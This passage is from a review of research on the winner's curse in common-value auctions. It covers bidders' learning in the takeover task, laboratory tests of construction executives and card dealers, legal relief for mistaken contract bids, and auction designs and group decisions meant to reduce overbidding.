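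Kagel and Levin compare bidders' learning with research on chess. After a glance at a position from a real game, experts remember far more of the pieces than novices do, because they recognize familiar groups such as a castled king. When experimenters scatter the pieces at random, the experts do no better than the novices. Someone who has learned to bid in one kind of auction may likewise depend on features that other auctions lack.

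### Repeating the takeover task

The takeover task should be easy to learn because the buyer faces no rivals and sees the result of each offer immediately. The best offer is zero, but most people start by offering between 50 and 75.

In *An evaluation of learning in the bilateral winner's curse*, Ball, Bazerman and Carroll (1991) had 72 students play 20 rounds with feedback on their results. Only 5 students learned to avoid losing offers, and the researchers concluded that the opportunity to learn had not eliminated the winner's curse.

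Grosskopf, Bereby-Meyer and Bazerman (2007), in *On the Robustness of the Winner's Curse Phenomenon*, looked for ways to help people understand the task. They gave participants versions with different numbers, asked them to compare the versions, showed them the full history of their own choices and results, and replaced the computer with a human seller. The researchers were surprised that none of these changes improved participants' understanding.

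Students in the auctions, by contrast, improved considerably in 30 rounds. The arithmetic of the two tasks suggests why.

### Why a losing offer is hard to give up

Suppose a buyer offers 60 in each of 100 rounds. On average, the owner refuses 40 times, and the buyer profits 20 times and loses money 40 times. The profits average 15 and the losses average 30, so he loses an average of 9 per round. He profits often enough to believe that his method is sound and that he has been unlucky.

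If he tries 30 instead, his average loss drops to 2.25 per round. But one-third of his purchases still make a profit, as they would at any other price. A buyer who judges his offers by how often a purchase makes a profit will find no reason to prefer a lower one.

A bidder could compare average results instead, but the differences are hard to see. A single offer of 60 can lose as much as 60 or gain as much as 30, with a standard deviation of about 21. Cutting the offer to 50 reduces the average loss by only 2.75 per round, and chance can easily hide a difference of that size over 20 rounds.

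Refusals are even more misleading. An owner who refuses 60 has a firm worth more than 60 to him, and about 80 on average. If the buyer learns afterwards that the firm would have been worth 120 to him, he sees a large profit he missed by offering too little. Losing purchases give him a reason to offer less, and refusals seem to give him a reason to offer more. At a price of 60, the two are equally common.

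With hindsight, the best offer in any round equals the firm's value to its owner, because that is the lowest price the owner will accept, and the buyer gains half that value. Those values average 50, so a buyer who moves each offer part of the way towards the previous round's best offer will keep hovering around 50. Although he adjusts after every result, he never approaches zero, because the offer that would have been best in each past round is a poor guide to the best offer when the value is unknown.

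Feedback in an auction is much clearer for a beginner. The next table shows results for six bidders who all shade their bids by the same amount when ε = $15.

| Everyone shades by | Winner's average result | Share of wins that lose money |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | −$10.71 | 98% |
| $5 | −$5.71 | 91% |
| $10 | −$0.71 | 67% |
| $12 | +$1.29 | 47% |
| $15 | +$4.29 | 0% |

When bidders are naive, the winner loses money in nearly every auction, so they can easily see that their bids are too high. As they improve, the results become mixed. When bidders shade by $10, one winner in three makes a profit, about the same success rate as in the takeover task, although the average winner still loses. This could help explain why shading rises quickly from very low levels and then settles close to the break-even amount. Some of the slowdown must have other causes, because the business and economics students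 started further from that amount than other students of the same sex and still finished behind them.

Bereby-Meyer and Grosskopf (2008), in *Overcoming the Winner's Curse*, blamed the persistence of bad offers in the takeover task on noisy results combined with people's tendency to repeat whatever has paid off. If so, less variable results should help even if nobody explains the problem. When they reduced the variance of the feedback, performance improved significantly.

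If a buyer's offer of 60 applied to 25 firms at once and he saw only the average result, he would still lose 9 per firm on average, but the standard deviation of the result he saw would fall from about 21 to about 4. He would see a loss almost every time, while a buyer who bids for one firm at a time sees a loss in only 40 per cent of rounds.

Fudenberg and Peysakhovich (2016), in *Recency, Records, and Recaps*, studied how people use past results in a similar problem, in which the seller knows the item's value and the buyer does not. Models in which people heavily weight their most recent results described the behaviour better than full rationality or cursed equilibrium did. Such a buyer may cut his offer after a loss and raise it again after a lucky purchase, however many rounds he has played.

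Poor memory cannot be the only reason buyers miss the best offer, because a written record of past outcomes did little to help them. Fudenberg and Peysakhovich gave some buyers such a record and told others what different choices would have earned, but neither brought buyers much closer to the best offer. Showing average results brought them most of the way. People seem to have trouble turning a long list of gains and losses into an average, or giving old entries as much weight as the latest one.

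More feedback helps bidders learn when most of it favours the better choice. This explains why Armantier found that observing other bidders speeds up learning, while information about other choices failed to help in the takeover task. Beginners who watch an auction repeatedly see other people's high bids lose money. In the takeover task, much of the feedback does not favour the better choice, because a buyer who learns what a refused firm was worth sees a profit that he missed.

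No study of the takeover task had people make as many decisions as a super-experienced bidder has made, so these studies do not rule out slow improvement over hundreds of rounds. They also do not show that people who learned from averages to make better offers could explain why those offers were better, or would recognize the same problem in an auction.

| Conditions | Effect on bidding | Evidence |
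|---|---|---|
| **Improvement** | | |
| Up to 66 auctions over two weeks, real losses, all bids and signals posted | Average winner went from losing $2.47 to earning 75 cents | Casari and colleagues |
| Starting balance large enough to survive early mistakes | Shading rose about three times as much for women, and by more for men | Casari and colleagues |
| Seeing opponents' bids and earnings | Faster movement towards equilibrium | Armantier |
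| Practice in first-price auctions, then ascending auctions | Better results in the new auction | Kagel |
| Takeover task with less variable feedback | Significantly better offers | Bereby-Meyer and Grosskopf |
| Seller better informed than buyer, averages of past results shown | Most of the way to the best offer | Fudenberg and Peysakhovich |
| **Little or no improvement** | | |
| Balance topped up before each auction, 3 auctions in 30 paid | Overbidding worse than with immediate losses | Cox, Dinkin and Swarthout |
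| A rival who knows the true value | No faster learning among beginners | Kagel and Levin |
| Practice in small groups, then larger groups | Losses returned | Kagel and Levin |
| 12 experienced potential bidders | Curse still significant | EconPort |
| Practice in ascending auctions, then first-price auctions | No benefit | Kagel |
| Very long experience of the same auction | No curse, but under half of equilibrium profit | Kagel and Richard |
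| Takeover task with the result after every offer | 5 of 72 people learned | Ball and colleagues |
| Takeover task with full history, comparisons or a human seller | No better understanding | Grosskopf and colleagues |
| Seller better informed than buyer, with a record of outcomes or the results of other choices | Little effect | Fudenberg and Peysakhovich |

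## Construction contractors and other professional bidders

Students in the learning experiments practised for a few weeks at most, whereas construction contractors bid for work throughout their careers and lose money when they make mistakes. If long experience teaches people to allow for the selection effect, contractors should be good at it. Dyer, Kagel and Levin tested this in *A Comparison of Naive and Experienced Bidders in Common Value Offer Auctions* (1989) by having building executives bid under the same rules as students.

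### Executives and students under the same rules

Contractors compete to do a job, so the lowest bid wins and the winner's curse is the mirror image of the one in the standard laboratory auction. The bidder who most underestimates the cost tends to win. Suppose a job will cost $150 and four contractors have estimates within $12 of that. The lowest of the four will average $142.80. If everyone adds $5 to his estimate, the winner receives $147.80 on average for work that costs him $150. He needs to add $7.20 to break even on average, and the equilibrium mark-up is about $12, which would earn him $4.80.

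Dyer and colleagues drew each cost from the range $50 to $250 and set ε at $6, $12 or $24. Bidders started with $10 or $20, and the other rules followed Kagel and Levin's earlier auctions. Three of the four sessions used upper-level economics students at the University of Houston. The fourth used five executives from local construction companies, who averaged more than 20 years in the industry. All but one had spent many years preparing bids.

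| With four bidders | Students (96 auctions) | Executives (24 auctions) |
|---|---|---|
| Winner's average profit | −$0.37 | −$1.01 |
| Equilibrium profit | $5.02 | $5.42 |
| Winning bids too low to break even | 66% | 67% |
| All bids too low to break even | 55% | 49% |
| Auctions won by the lowest estimate | 71% | 79% |

The executives did better than the students on only the last two of these measures, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Their average loss of $1.01 could easily be due to chance, because there were only 24 auctions and the results varied widely. But their average profit was more than four standard errors below the equilibrium profit, which is hard to attribute to chance. Neither group improved noticeably during a session.

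As uncertainty rose, the executives' losses grew from a small amount when ε was $6, while the students' losses shrank and became profits when it reached $24. Dyer and colleagues suggest that the students disliked risk and so added more to their estimates when these were less precise, while the executives hardly cared about such small sums. A contractor who adds his usual margin to every job, however uncertain its cost, would show the same pattern as the executives.

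After 24 auctions, two students with laboratory experience joined the five executives to make a group of seven. Losses grew.

| | Four bidders (equilibrium) | Seven bidders (equilibrium) |
|---|---|---|
| ε = $12 | −$0.57 ($5.08) | −$1.98 ($3.97) |
| ε = $24 | −$2.77 ($7.94) | −$3.22 ($4.11) |

Students may have submitted some of the losing bids in the larger group. The executives were right to raise their bids when the group grew, but they raised them only slightly, which was not enough. Students in earlier experiments had bid more aggressively when their groups grew. Dyer and colleagues warn against reading much into this difference, because those students had been making money when the new rivals arrived, while the executives had been losing money and so had a reason to be careful.

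In 11 of the seven-bidder auctions, the experimenters also announced the highest cost estimate. Rational bidders should have lowered their prices by $1.60 on average, but the winning price rose by $2.91. Kagel and Levin had found the same reversal with students. With so few auctions, the evidence here is borderline (t = 1.87).

The result comes from one session with five people. Dyer and colleagues reject the idea that the executives were not trying. The group listened closely and asked sensible questions, and equilibrium bidding would have earned each of them nearly $100 over three hours. Their bids also followed their estimates and moved in the right direction when ε or the number of bidders changed, which random bidding would not have done. This is convincing evidence that they were trying, but it does not show that they thought as hard about a dollar or two as they would about a contract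 on which their firm depended.

### Getting out of a bid that is too low

These executives were successful in business, although bidding this way there would soon have bankrupted them. Still, contractors sometimes lose heavily. Everyone Dyer and colleagues interviewed could describe a project that had gone badly wrong, and they blamed mistakes in measuring quantities from the drawings, faulty pricing formulas, labour trouble, unreliable subcontractors and the weather.

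Dyer and Kagel (1996), in *Bidding in Common Value Auctions*, used interviews and industry data to explain how contractors survive the winner's curse. They found that contractors can often get out of a bid that proves too low, that they have learned to evaluate jobs in ways that help them avoid such bids, and that costs differ from one firm to another.

A contractor who has bid too low by mistake can sometimes withdraw the bid. Contractors on public projects commonly submit a bid bond, a guarantee that they forfeit if they win and refuse the work. *Capital Construction Bids* (New York State Education Department, 2009) summarizes a New York law that lets a contractor who made a mistake withdraw without losing the bond. The public agency must learn of the mistake before it awards the contract or within three days of opening the bids, whichever period is shorter, and the contractor must meet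 some further conditions. In 1995, the UNC School of Government described a situation in North Carolina in which a contractor hears the bids read out, worries that his own is too low, checks his figures and finds that without an error his bid would have been 10 per cent higher. State law and older principles of fairness both allow him to withdraw for some kinds of mistake but not others.

The American Society of Civil Engineers' *Can owners hold contractors to their erroneous bids* (2026) reports a West Virginia case in which a contractor, Olympus, bid $708,000 less than it intended. Its owner testified that the error would have threatened the company's survival. The trial court found it unconscionable to make Olympus do the work at that price. The state's highways agency appealed, arguing that the law did not let anyone withdraw after the bids were opened, but the appeal court rejected that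 argument.

Dyer and Kagel describe these ways of escaping a low bid as "mutually beneficial to both buyers and sellers". An owner who holds the lowest bidder to a price that is too low may end up with a bankrupt contractor and a half-finished building, so releasing the bidder can be cheaper.

Being able to withdraw a bid also reduces a contractor's need for the contingent reasoning that people in the laboratory fail at, which is working out in advance what winning would imply about their estimate. The North Carolina contractor learns that he has won and by how much, and can then look for an error while he still has time to withdraw. In the laboratory auctions, bidders saw the other bids only after their losses were final.

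According to *Mistakes in Bids*, a Virginia Tech textbook chapter, a clerical mistake, such as a wrong total for a column of figures, justifies withdrawing a bid, but a mistake of judgment, such as expecting too much of a pile-driving crew, does not. In an Iowa case, a court released a contractor who had written down the wrong price for a subcontractor at the last minute. Roads & Bridges' *Good at math?* reports that another court also treated a contractor's failure to enter a subcontractor's revised price in his spreadsheet as a clerical mistake, though it adds that other states might have decided the case differently. A contractor who has been too optimistic must do the work or lose his bond.

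Releasing contractors from clerical errors removes some of the worst winning bids, because a competition for the lowest price favours bidders who left something out. Bilginsoy (1999), in *Labor Market Regulation and the Winner's Curse*, cites an earlier study of contracting by Gates, who listed drawing errors, incomplete plans and plain mistakes among the sources of uncertainty, and thought plain mistakes were more likely to make an estimate too low than too high. Relief does not cover errors of judgment, so contractors who misjudged the ground or the labour market still bear their losses.

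Timing further limits the protection. ENR's *Dealing with bid errors* explains that a court can release a bidder only if it can put both parties back where they were before the mistake. In a Texas case, the bidder could not withdraw because the owner had already bought land for the building, relying on the bid.

Change orders give contractors a second way to try to recover some of the loss from bidding too low. When the owner alters the plans during construction, the contractor names a price for the extra work, and the owner cannot easily invite rival bids. On the Canadian school projects that Bilginsoy studied, change orders averaged 2.6 per cent of the winning bid before 1992 and 1.8 per cent afterwards. Only the profit on that work could offset a loss on the main contract, so change orders would not have covered the loss from a serious underestimate.

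General contractors can also pass on part of the risk to the subcontractors whose prices they use in their bids. JLC's *How a Bidding Error Can Turn Into a Disaster* warns subcontractors that they may have to honour a mistaken price, even without signing anything, if the general contractor relied on it to win the job and would otherwise suffer significant damage. The subcontractor then bears the loss, unless his bid included a clause that let him correct mistakes.

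### Better estimates and different costs

Contractors also avoid bad bids in the first place by estimating jobs well. Judging from the causes of loss that executives described to Dyer and colleagues, an estimator has to measure quantities from the drawings, apply a pricing formula that suits the job, and predict the weather and how the crew and subcontractors will perform. Someone who has built 20 schools can compare a new estimate with what those schools cost, which the laboratory executives could not do with an abstract number between $50 and $250.

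More accurate estimates reduce the correction a bidder needs. With seven bidders, the break-even mark-up is three-quarters of ε, so halving every bidder's error also halves the amount each has to add. A contractor can then use a fixed margin that would be much too small for a less predictable job, even if he does not know why it is enough.

The other difference is that contractors' costs vary for reasons unrelated to estimation. After hearing the instructions, someone in the executives' session asked, "What is my overhead at this time?" Overhead was irrelevant in the experiment, where the item cost everyone the same, but it matters a great deal in business. A firm with an idle crew and equipment can do a job for less than a firm that would have to turn other work away, so if the idle firm wins, its low bid may simply reflect its low cost.

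The selection effect is weaker when some of the variation in contractors' estimates comes from real cost differences. Suppose a contractor's estimate is $40,000 below the average for the job. If all the variation comes from errors, he has probably underestimated by about $40,000. If errors account for a quarter of the variance and real cost differences for the rest, he should expect to have underestimated by about $10,000 and to have a real cost advantage of about $30,000. This assumes that the errors and the cost differences are independent and normally distributed.

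### Evidence from real contracts

Bilginsoy's records cover 54 public school projects in British Columbia between 1989 and 1995, which drew 452 bids from 81 contractors. In March 1992, the province began to set wages for such projects. Wages made up about 30 per cent of construction costs, so the policy removed a source of uncertainty that all the bidders shared.

The winning bid was on average 1.91 per cent below the next lowest before the policy and 0.93 per cent below it afterwards. The comparable gap for offshore oil leases was about 50 per cent. Dyer and Kagel made the same comparison between construction contracts and oil leases and concluded that contractors face a much smaller selection effect.

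The gap is a poor measure of the winner's error, however, because the runner-up has probably underestimated the cost too. With seven bidders and ε = $12 in the executives' auction, the two lowest estimates are $3 apart on average, or 2 per cent of the average cost of $150. That is about the same as the gap in British Columbia before 1992. Yet the lowest estimate is $9 too low on average, and the executives lost money in that auction. Their estimates were therefore not unusually spread out by the standards of their trade. The laboratory auction was harder because all of the spread came from error.

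Bilginsoy also found that before 1992, contractors bid higher when they faced more competitors, as they would if they were adding a surcharge to protect themselves against the selection effect. After the wage rules took effect, they bid lower when they faced more competitors, as expected if most of the remaining cost differences were private. He infers that the rules had made the winner's curse less of a concern.

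This is indirect evidence that contractors adjust for the selection effect, because Bilginsoy assumed that they bid optimally and used their bids to infer which kind of uncertainty they faced. He did not have reliable figures for what the projects should have cost, and any other changes in the province's building market around 1992 could also have affected the bids. The other contracting studies he reviews are divided. Thiel (1988) found some evidence that highway contractors add a margin against the winner's curse, and Levin and Smith (1991) published a reply. Gaver and Zimmerman (1977) found that highway bids fell as the number of bidders rose, as they should when costs are private.

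### Card dealers in familiar and unfamiliar roles

In contracting, it is hard to separate bidders' skill from their private costs and their ways to avoid losses. Harrison and List (2007), in *Naturally Occurring Markets and Exogenous Laboratory Experiments*, studied a simpler market, a sports card show in Tucson, Arizona, where dealers trade for a living and most visitors have much less experience.

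Harrison and List first ran an abstract auction with the usual rules, in which the highest bid won an imaginary item. Its true value was $94.33, ε was $6 or $12, and groups had four or seven bidders. Each person saw the results of at least ten practice auctions, then bid once for real money. In some groups everyone had a signal. In others, one bidder, the insider, knew the exact value, and the rest knew that he did. Harrison and List assigned the roles at random, so a dealer could be one of the less informed bidders, which they say rarely happens at a show.

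When nobody had inside information, dealers bid $2.23 less than non-dealers in groups of four and nearly $2.40 less in groups of seven. Dealers also responded more to uncertainty, lowering their bids by 94 cents for each extra dollar of ε, close to the full dollar that equilibrium requires, while non-dealers lowered theirs by 62 cents. Dealers therefore suffered the winner's curse much less often, although the auction did not involve cards.

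Dealers who bid against an insider were about 24 percentage points more likely to bid above the break-even amount than dealers in auctions without an insider. Harrison and List conclude that dealers use a bidding rule that works in familiar roles, including in the laboratory, but often fails in unfamiliar ones.

The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is weaker. An insider makes the other bidders more likely to overpay, because outsiders tend to win when the insider knows that the price is too high. With four bidders, an outsider has to shade by 69 per cent of ε to break even, compared with 60 per cent when nobody has inside information. A dealer who always shaded by 65 per cent would therefore count as a victim of the curse only in auctions with an insider. The error was more common with an insider in the sample as a whole, and dealers still made it less often than non-dealers.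 Harrison and List found no significant difference between the two settings in how far, in dollars, the dealers bid above break-even.

A second experiment sold unopened packs of 1990 baseball cards, which cost about $10 in shops. Each pack held ten cards drawn at random from a set of 264, so the chance of finding the most sought-after, Sammy Sosa's rookie card, was about 4 per cent. Participants intended to open the pack and sell the cards, so it had a common value. Dealers bidding against dealers offered about $3.10 on average, and non-dealers bidding against non-dealers offered about $4.30, but the difference was not statistically significant. When one dealer joined three non-dealers, the non-dealers raised their bids by about $1.50, although in theory they should have bid roughly the same as before. They won ten packs for every one that a dealer won.

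Nobody knows what an unopened pack is worth, so we cannot tell from the card auctions who overpaid. Dealers may also have bid less because they are used to buying cheaply and reselling at a profit. But the non-dealers were in a familiar role, since ordinary collectors at a show are used to trading with people who know more than they do, and they still bid more when they should not have. Familiarity with a role does not seem to be enough to prevent this mistake without regular trading experience.

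Other evidence suggests that people can learn to bid against someone better informed. Harrison and List cite Hendricks and Porter (1988), who studied sales of oil leases beside tracts already known to contain oil or gas. Firms without a neighbouring lease bid cautiously, as they should when a rival knows more about the site. Kagel and Levin found that inexperienced students lost money when they won against an insider, but students who had attended at least two earlier sessions made about 50 cents per win, with seven bidders and ε = $18. The experimenters had not invited back anyone who had gone bankrupt, though, so part of the difference is due to selection.

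### Rules of thumb or a missing part of the task

Dyer and colleagues concluded that the executives had learned rules that worked in their own trade but could not apply them in the laboratory. On this view, experienced people do well because they know a particular market well, and outside it they bid much like novices. Kagel and Levin support this with research showing that people rarely transfer what they have learned to a new setting unless trained to do so, and that transfer is less likely the more the settings differ.

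Another interpretation is that the laboratory left out the features that make contracting manageable. Contractors can withdraw some mistaken bids and renegotiate when plans change, and they win many jobs because their costs are lower. Without these features, an experiment tests a skill that contractors may seldom need, so failing at it is weak evidence of how well they do their work. Dyer and Kagel accept much of this, saying that neither the standard theory nor the laboratory fully represents the contractors' environment.

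Harrison and List designed their experiment to help separate these explanations. Card dealers are normally protected by auctioneers who offer a full refund for a limited time, and by other dealers, who can punish unfair dealing at later shows. If dealers had relied on these protections, they should have overbid once the experimenters removed them. They bid cautiously in both experiments, which suggests that they follow a cautious bidding rule that doesn't depend on the protections. The abstract auction is the better evidence because its item had a known value.

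The dealers' rule also worked in an unfamiliar laboratory, whereas the executives' rules did not. The transfer may have been easier for the dealers because they regularly decide how much to pay for an object of uncertain value, as bidders did in the abstract auction. Executives are skilled mainly at estimating what a building will cost, and the experimenters had done that step for them. The dealers also had at least ten practice auctions before their only real bid, while the executives had only one practice auction. The extra practice cannot explain the whole difference, because the executives then bid for money in 24 auctions with full results and did not improve.

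The executives' failure to improve is the best evidence that they did not understand the selection effect. Contractors may never have needed to understand it, and can do well in business without doing so, because the industry has protections that the laboratory lacked. But the missing protections do not explain why the executives failed to add more to their bids after seeing the bidder with the lowest estimate win and lose money round after round. Someone who knew why his margin was usually large enough would have noticed that the laboratory offered no way out of a bad bid, and would have raised his margin.

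No experiment has measured how much contractors' bidding rules and the protections available to them each help them avoid the winner's curse. Such an experiment would have executives bid in several versions of the same auction, one with a right to withdraw after hearing the other bids, one with private cost differences, and one with neither. Dyer and Kagel's explanation rests on interviews and industry data, so it shows how contractors could avoid the curse but not how much each factor helps.

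The five executives' laboratory losses show that professional experience does not always protect people from the winner's curse. Five people are too few to show how common the error is among contractors, and losses in a laboratory are not evidence that contractors lose money on real jobs. Records of real contracts cover many bids by people with a great deal at stake but, like the oil-lease records, do not include the bidders' private estimates. Kagel and Levin list claims of a winner's curse in book publishing, baseball's free-agent market, corporate takeovers and property auctions. These claims are open to the same doubts as the one about oil leases.

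As with the students who came back for a second session, successful professionals may be a skilled group partly because less skilled bidders left. Dyer and colleagues acknowledged this. They expect the curse to be strongest in new markets, in markets with high turnover, and among people who bid too rarely to learn from the results. Testing that would mean following firms from their first bids, including the firms that failed.

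## Ways to reduce overbidding without experience

Rules about withdrawing mistaken bids protect contractors who do not understand the selection effect. Researchers have looked for similar ways to protect beginners, who otherwise must lose money before they learn to bid less. Some remedies build the correction into the price, some give bidders information or advice they must apply themselves, and one only gives them a stronger reason to be careful.

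### A payment rule that does the shading

Beginners tend to bid too close to their signals, so Levin and Reiss (2020), in *Can we overcome the Winner's Curse by (behavioral) Auction Design?*, designed a sealed-bid auction in which bidders should bid their signals. The highest bidder still wins but pays the average of the second-highest bid and the lowest bid.

In the earlier example, six signals are spread evenly around a true value of $500, from $489.29 to $510.71. If everyone bids their signal, the winner pays $497.86, the midpoint between $506.43 and $489.29, and earns $2.14. With the same bids in a first-price auction, the winner would have paid $510.71.

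Bidders do not gain by bidding above their signals. The winner's bid does not affect the price, so bidding higher changes the outcome only when it beats someone with a higher signal. The price is then at least the midpoint between the highest and lowest signals. That midpoint is the best estimate of the item's value, so the extra win earns no profit on average.

Levin and Reiss also tested a rule under which the winner pays the average of the other bids, with the second-highest counted twice. Bidding one's signal is an equilibrium under this rule too. In experiments at Maastricht University, they compared both rules with ascending auctions, using groups of four inexperienced bidders who each started with €10.

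| Auction, ε = €18 | Winner's average profit | Equilibrium profit |
|---|---|---|
| Ascending | €1.81 | €2.48 |
| Winner pays average of second-highest and lowest bids | −€0.17 | €2.96 |
| Winner pays average of all bids, with his own replaced | −€0.31 | €1.16 |

Winners under the new rules lost a little, while beginners in earlier first-price auctions with a similar equilibrium profit lost more than $2. But those auctions had a smaller error range and took place in other laboratories, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Under the first rule, 41 per cent of bidders still went bankrupt, compared with 27 per cent in the ascending auctions.

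Few people simply bid their own estimate. Excluding the highest bid in each auction, only 13 per cent of bids under the first rule came within 90 cents of the bidder's signal. Raising a bid may not seem to increase what the bidder pays when other people's bids set the price. Levin and Reiss point out that a seller using their rule could honestly tell people to bid their own estimate, and that no such simple advice exists for the usual auctions.

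They conclude that the second rule limits overbidding better than the first and performs as well as an ascending auction. In the auctions shown above, though, winners lost money under the second rule and made money in the ascending auctions.

Governments in Taiwan, Switzerland and Italy have used versions of an average-bid rule when buying goods and services, partly because winners who bid too low go bankrupt and leave projects unfinished. Levin and Reiss's own rules have been tested only in the laboratory.

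### Watching rivals drop out

In the ascending auctions, a clock raises the price and each bidder decides when to leave. Bidders who leave cannot return, and everyone sees the price at which each one left. The last bidder remaining pays the price at which the last rival left.

A rational bidder with the lowest signal leaves when the price reaches that signal. The others can then work out the lowest signal, and each leaves at the midpoint between that signal and his own. In the six-signal example, the last rival leaves at $497.86, the same price as under Levin and Reiss's first rule, which they designed to reproduce this outcome.

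The signal-averaging rule that people seem to follow gives the same price here, because the last rival averages five signals, from $489.29 to $506.43, and also drops out at $497.86.

Levin, Kagel and Richard (1996), in *Revenue Effects and Information Processing in English Common Value Auctions*, tested whether this helps beginners. The table gives winners' average profit, with the equilibrium profit in brackets.

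| Bidders | ε | First-price auction | Ascending auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $6 | −$2.13 ($2.76) | −$0.58 ($1.23) |
| 4 | $12 | −$1.32 ($5.01) | −$0.78 ($2.25) |
| 4 | $24 | $1.20 ($9.83) | $0.11 ($1.73) |
| 7 | $6 | −$3.85 ($0.99) | −$1.87 ($0.89) |
| 7 | $12 | −$3.75 ($2.76) | −$1.80 ($1.68) |

Wherever beginners lost money in first-price auctions, they also lost money in ascending ones, but less. Beginners seem to get clearer information from an announcement of the lowest signal than from seeing rivals drop out. In unpublished sessions with six beginners and ε = $12, Kagel and Levin found that winners of ordinary ascending auctions lost $1.55 on average, while winners who had heard the lowest signal before the clock started earned $1.56. The difference is only weakly significant.

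These experiments cannot show that seeing rivals drop out is what helped, because the first-price and ascending auctions also had different rules for setting the price. *Why are open ascending auctions popular?* (Offerman, Romagnoli and Ziegler, 2020) removed that difference by having the winner in every format pay a price set by the second-highest bidder. Its 300 subjects in Amsterdam bid in groups of five for items worth 100 points on average. Some groups saw their rivals drop out and others did not.

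Seeing the exits made no difference to prices, which averaged 103.9 points when exits were visible and 103.4 when they were hidden. Rational bidders would have paid about 97 and 96, respectively. If bidders had averaged the signals that the exits revealed, the price would have fallen to between 91 and 94.

The exits were poor evidence because some people with low signals stayed in too long. Those who had shared less money in a separate test stayed longer when others could see them leave, but not when exits were hidden. Offerman and colleagues suspect they wanted to mislead their rivals. Staying carried little risk, since they could leave as soon as somebody else did. The remaining bidders were right to give little weight to the earliest exits, but they gave too much to the latest one and too little to their own signals.

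Offerman and colleagues also ran a format closer to an online auction, in which people could raise the price by any amount and the highest bidder held the item provisionally. It produced the highest average price, 112.2 points. Many bidders made large raises that lost them money. People who seemed reluctant to give up things they already had, judging by two questionnaire items, tended to stay in the bidding too long.

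Signal errors in the Amsterdam experiment followed a bell curve, so every rival's signal was useful, whereas in Levin, Kagel and Richard's design the lowest signal was enough. This difference may have made the exits harder to use in Amsterdam. Even so, the Amsterdam experiment better tests what visible exits contribute, and its result suggests that some of the earlier gain came from the clock or the pricing rule.

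Governments have chosen ascending auctions for radio spectrum partly to limit the winner's curse, and Germany's regulator gave this as a reason for the open design of its 5G sale. Offerman and colleagues do not claim that their results apply to such sales, where bidders hire game theorists.

### Explanations and hints

A seller or employer could explain the problem to bidders without changing the auction. In *Same Process, Different Outcomes*, Casari, Zhang and Jackson (2015) reviewed nine experiments on the takeover task and found that overbidding persisted in all of them, even when experimenters gave hints or paid for good performance, when participants' intellectual reputations were at stake, and when participants were unusually analytical.

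Charness and Levin's fuller instructions helped when there were two card values but not when there were 100. Koch and Penczynski got a larger improvement by rewriting their auction's rules to spell out what winning implied, though most people facing human opponents still bid badly. Because the rules themselves changed, this result may overstate what a warning before an ordinary auction would achieve.

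People can also know what an item is worth and still overbid, as students did in *The Common Probability Auction Puzzle* after learning the value of the lottery ticket. Students in that study bid much better, without needing any extra insight, when the ticket's prize was known and only its chance of paying out was uncertain. Few sellers could use this, because most items have no known prize. Ngangoué and Schotter mention artwork of doubtful origin, where a collector may know what a genuine piece would fetch and be unsure only whether this one is genuine.

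Charness, Levin and Schmeidler (2014), as described by Koch and Penczynski, observed the winner's curse even when all bidders had the same public information. Bidders drew different estimates from the same facts, so the most optimistic one could still win and overpay.

### Deciding in groups

A firm could have several people agree on each bid, hoping that one of them will see the problem and explain it. Casari and colleagues tested this with 135 students at Purdue University, using two versions of the takeover task with a computerized seller.

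In the easy version, the firm had five possible values (38, 60, 90, 130 and 240). The best bid was 60, and a naive buyer would bid 90. In the hard version, it had 100 possible values, from 21 to 120. The best bid was 42, a naive buyer would bid about 64, and any bid above 63 lost money on average.

All the students first played six rounds alone. Some then played 20 more alone, and the others played 20 more in fixed groups of three. Each group member proposed a bid, the three discussed the proposals online for up to two minutes, and they then had three attempts to agree. If they failed, the group made no bid and earned nothing. The next table compares the first six rounds with the last eight.

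| | Best or near-best bids | Bids that lose money on average |
|---|---|---|
| Easy task, alone | 36% → 35% | 20% → 19% |
| Easy task, in groups | 31% → 52% | 18% → 11% |
| Hard task, alone | 16% → 23% | 70% → 68% |
| Hard task, in groups | 22% → 18% | 64% → 49% |

In the easy task, people bid better as soon as they joined groups. In the hard task, the share of near-best bids fell from 22 to 7 per cent in the first six group rounds, and losing bids rose to 75 per cent. Groups then improved with practice and by the end made fewer losing bids than people on their own, although the fall from their starting level was not statistically significant. The finding that groups do worse on hard problems is therefore based on the share of near-best bids, and on only ten groups.

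If one informed member had been able to persuade the other two, about 53 per cent of group bids in the hard task should have been near-best, but only 13 per cent were over all 20 rounds. When members disagreed, the group usually chose the middle proposal or a bid close to it, doing so in 77 per cent of cases in the easy task and 68 per cent in the hard one.

Choosing the middle proposal makes a group more likely than an individual to do what most people do. If each member has a one-in-five chance of proposing a losing bid, the middle proposal is a losing bid about one time in ten. If the chance is two in three, it is a losing bid about three times in four. The groups' initial rates of losing bids were close to these figures.

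Members rarely used their power to block a bad bid. Every group reached agreement in every round, although blocking a bid with an expected loss would have raised its members' expected earnings to zero. If everyone who had proposed a sound bid had blocked the loss-making ones, the share of loss-making bids would have fallen from about 10 to 1.5 per cent in the easy task, and from 60.5 to 48 per cent in the hard one. Casari and colleagues suspect that members felt pressure to conform. They also think that many students who proposed the best bid did not know why it was best, and so could not defend it.

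Evidence from auctions is less encouraging. Cox and Hayne (2006) had groups of five bid in sealed-bid common-value auctions. According to Casari and colleagues, people in groups earned more than people bidding alone when all members had the same information, and about the same when they had to pool separate information. Inexperienced groups and individuals both overbid heavily. Sutter, Kocher and Strauß (2009) found that groups of three in ascending auctions overbid more often than individuals and earned less. They attribute this to fiercer competition between groups, which could not happen in the takeover task because the buyer had no rivals.

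### A rival who knows the value

Kagel and Levin included an insider who knew exactly what the item was worth in some of their auctions, and hoped this would make the other bidders, the outsiders, more cautious. An outsider who wins has outbid the insider, which is a much clearer warning than outbidding people who are also guessing. They thought outsiders might be as wary as people are of used-car salesmen. They also considered that outsiders might instead bid more to make up for knowing less.

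The insider did not significantly change how beginners bid. With four bidders and ε = $6, 16 of the 17 highest outsider bids were too high to break even. With seven bidders, outsiders won all nine auctions and lost $3.68 on average, although the insiders bid only about $1 below the true value. These samples are small, but outsiders also lost money on average at every larger error range that Kagel and Levin tested.

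### What each remedy leaves to the bidder

The remedies that require the least insight from bidders did not always work best. Winners kept more money in ascending auctions than under Levin and Reiss's payment rules, even though ascending auctions require more insight. The table starts with the remedy that requires the least.

| Remedy | What the bidder still has to work out | Use outside the laboratory |
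|---|---|---|
| Payment rule that includes the correction | That he should bid his own estimate | Some governments use related average-bid rules |
| Ascending auction with visible exits | That rivals who leave early have lower estimates | Common in spectrum sales |
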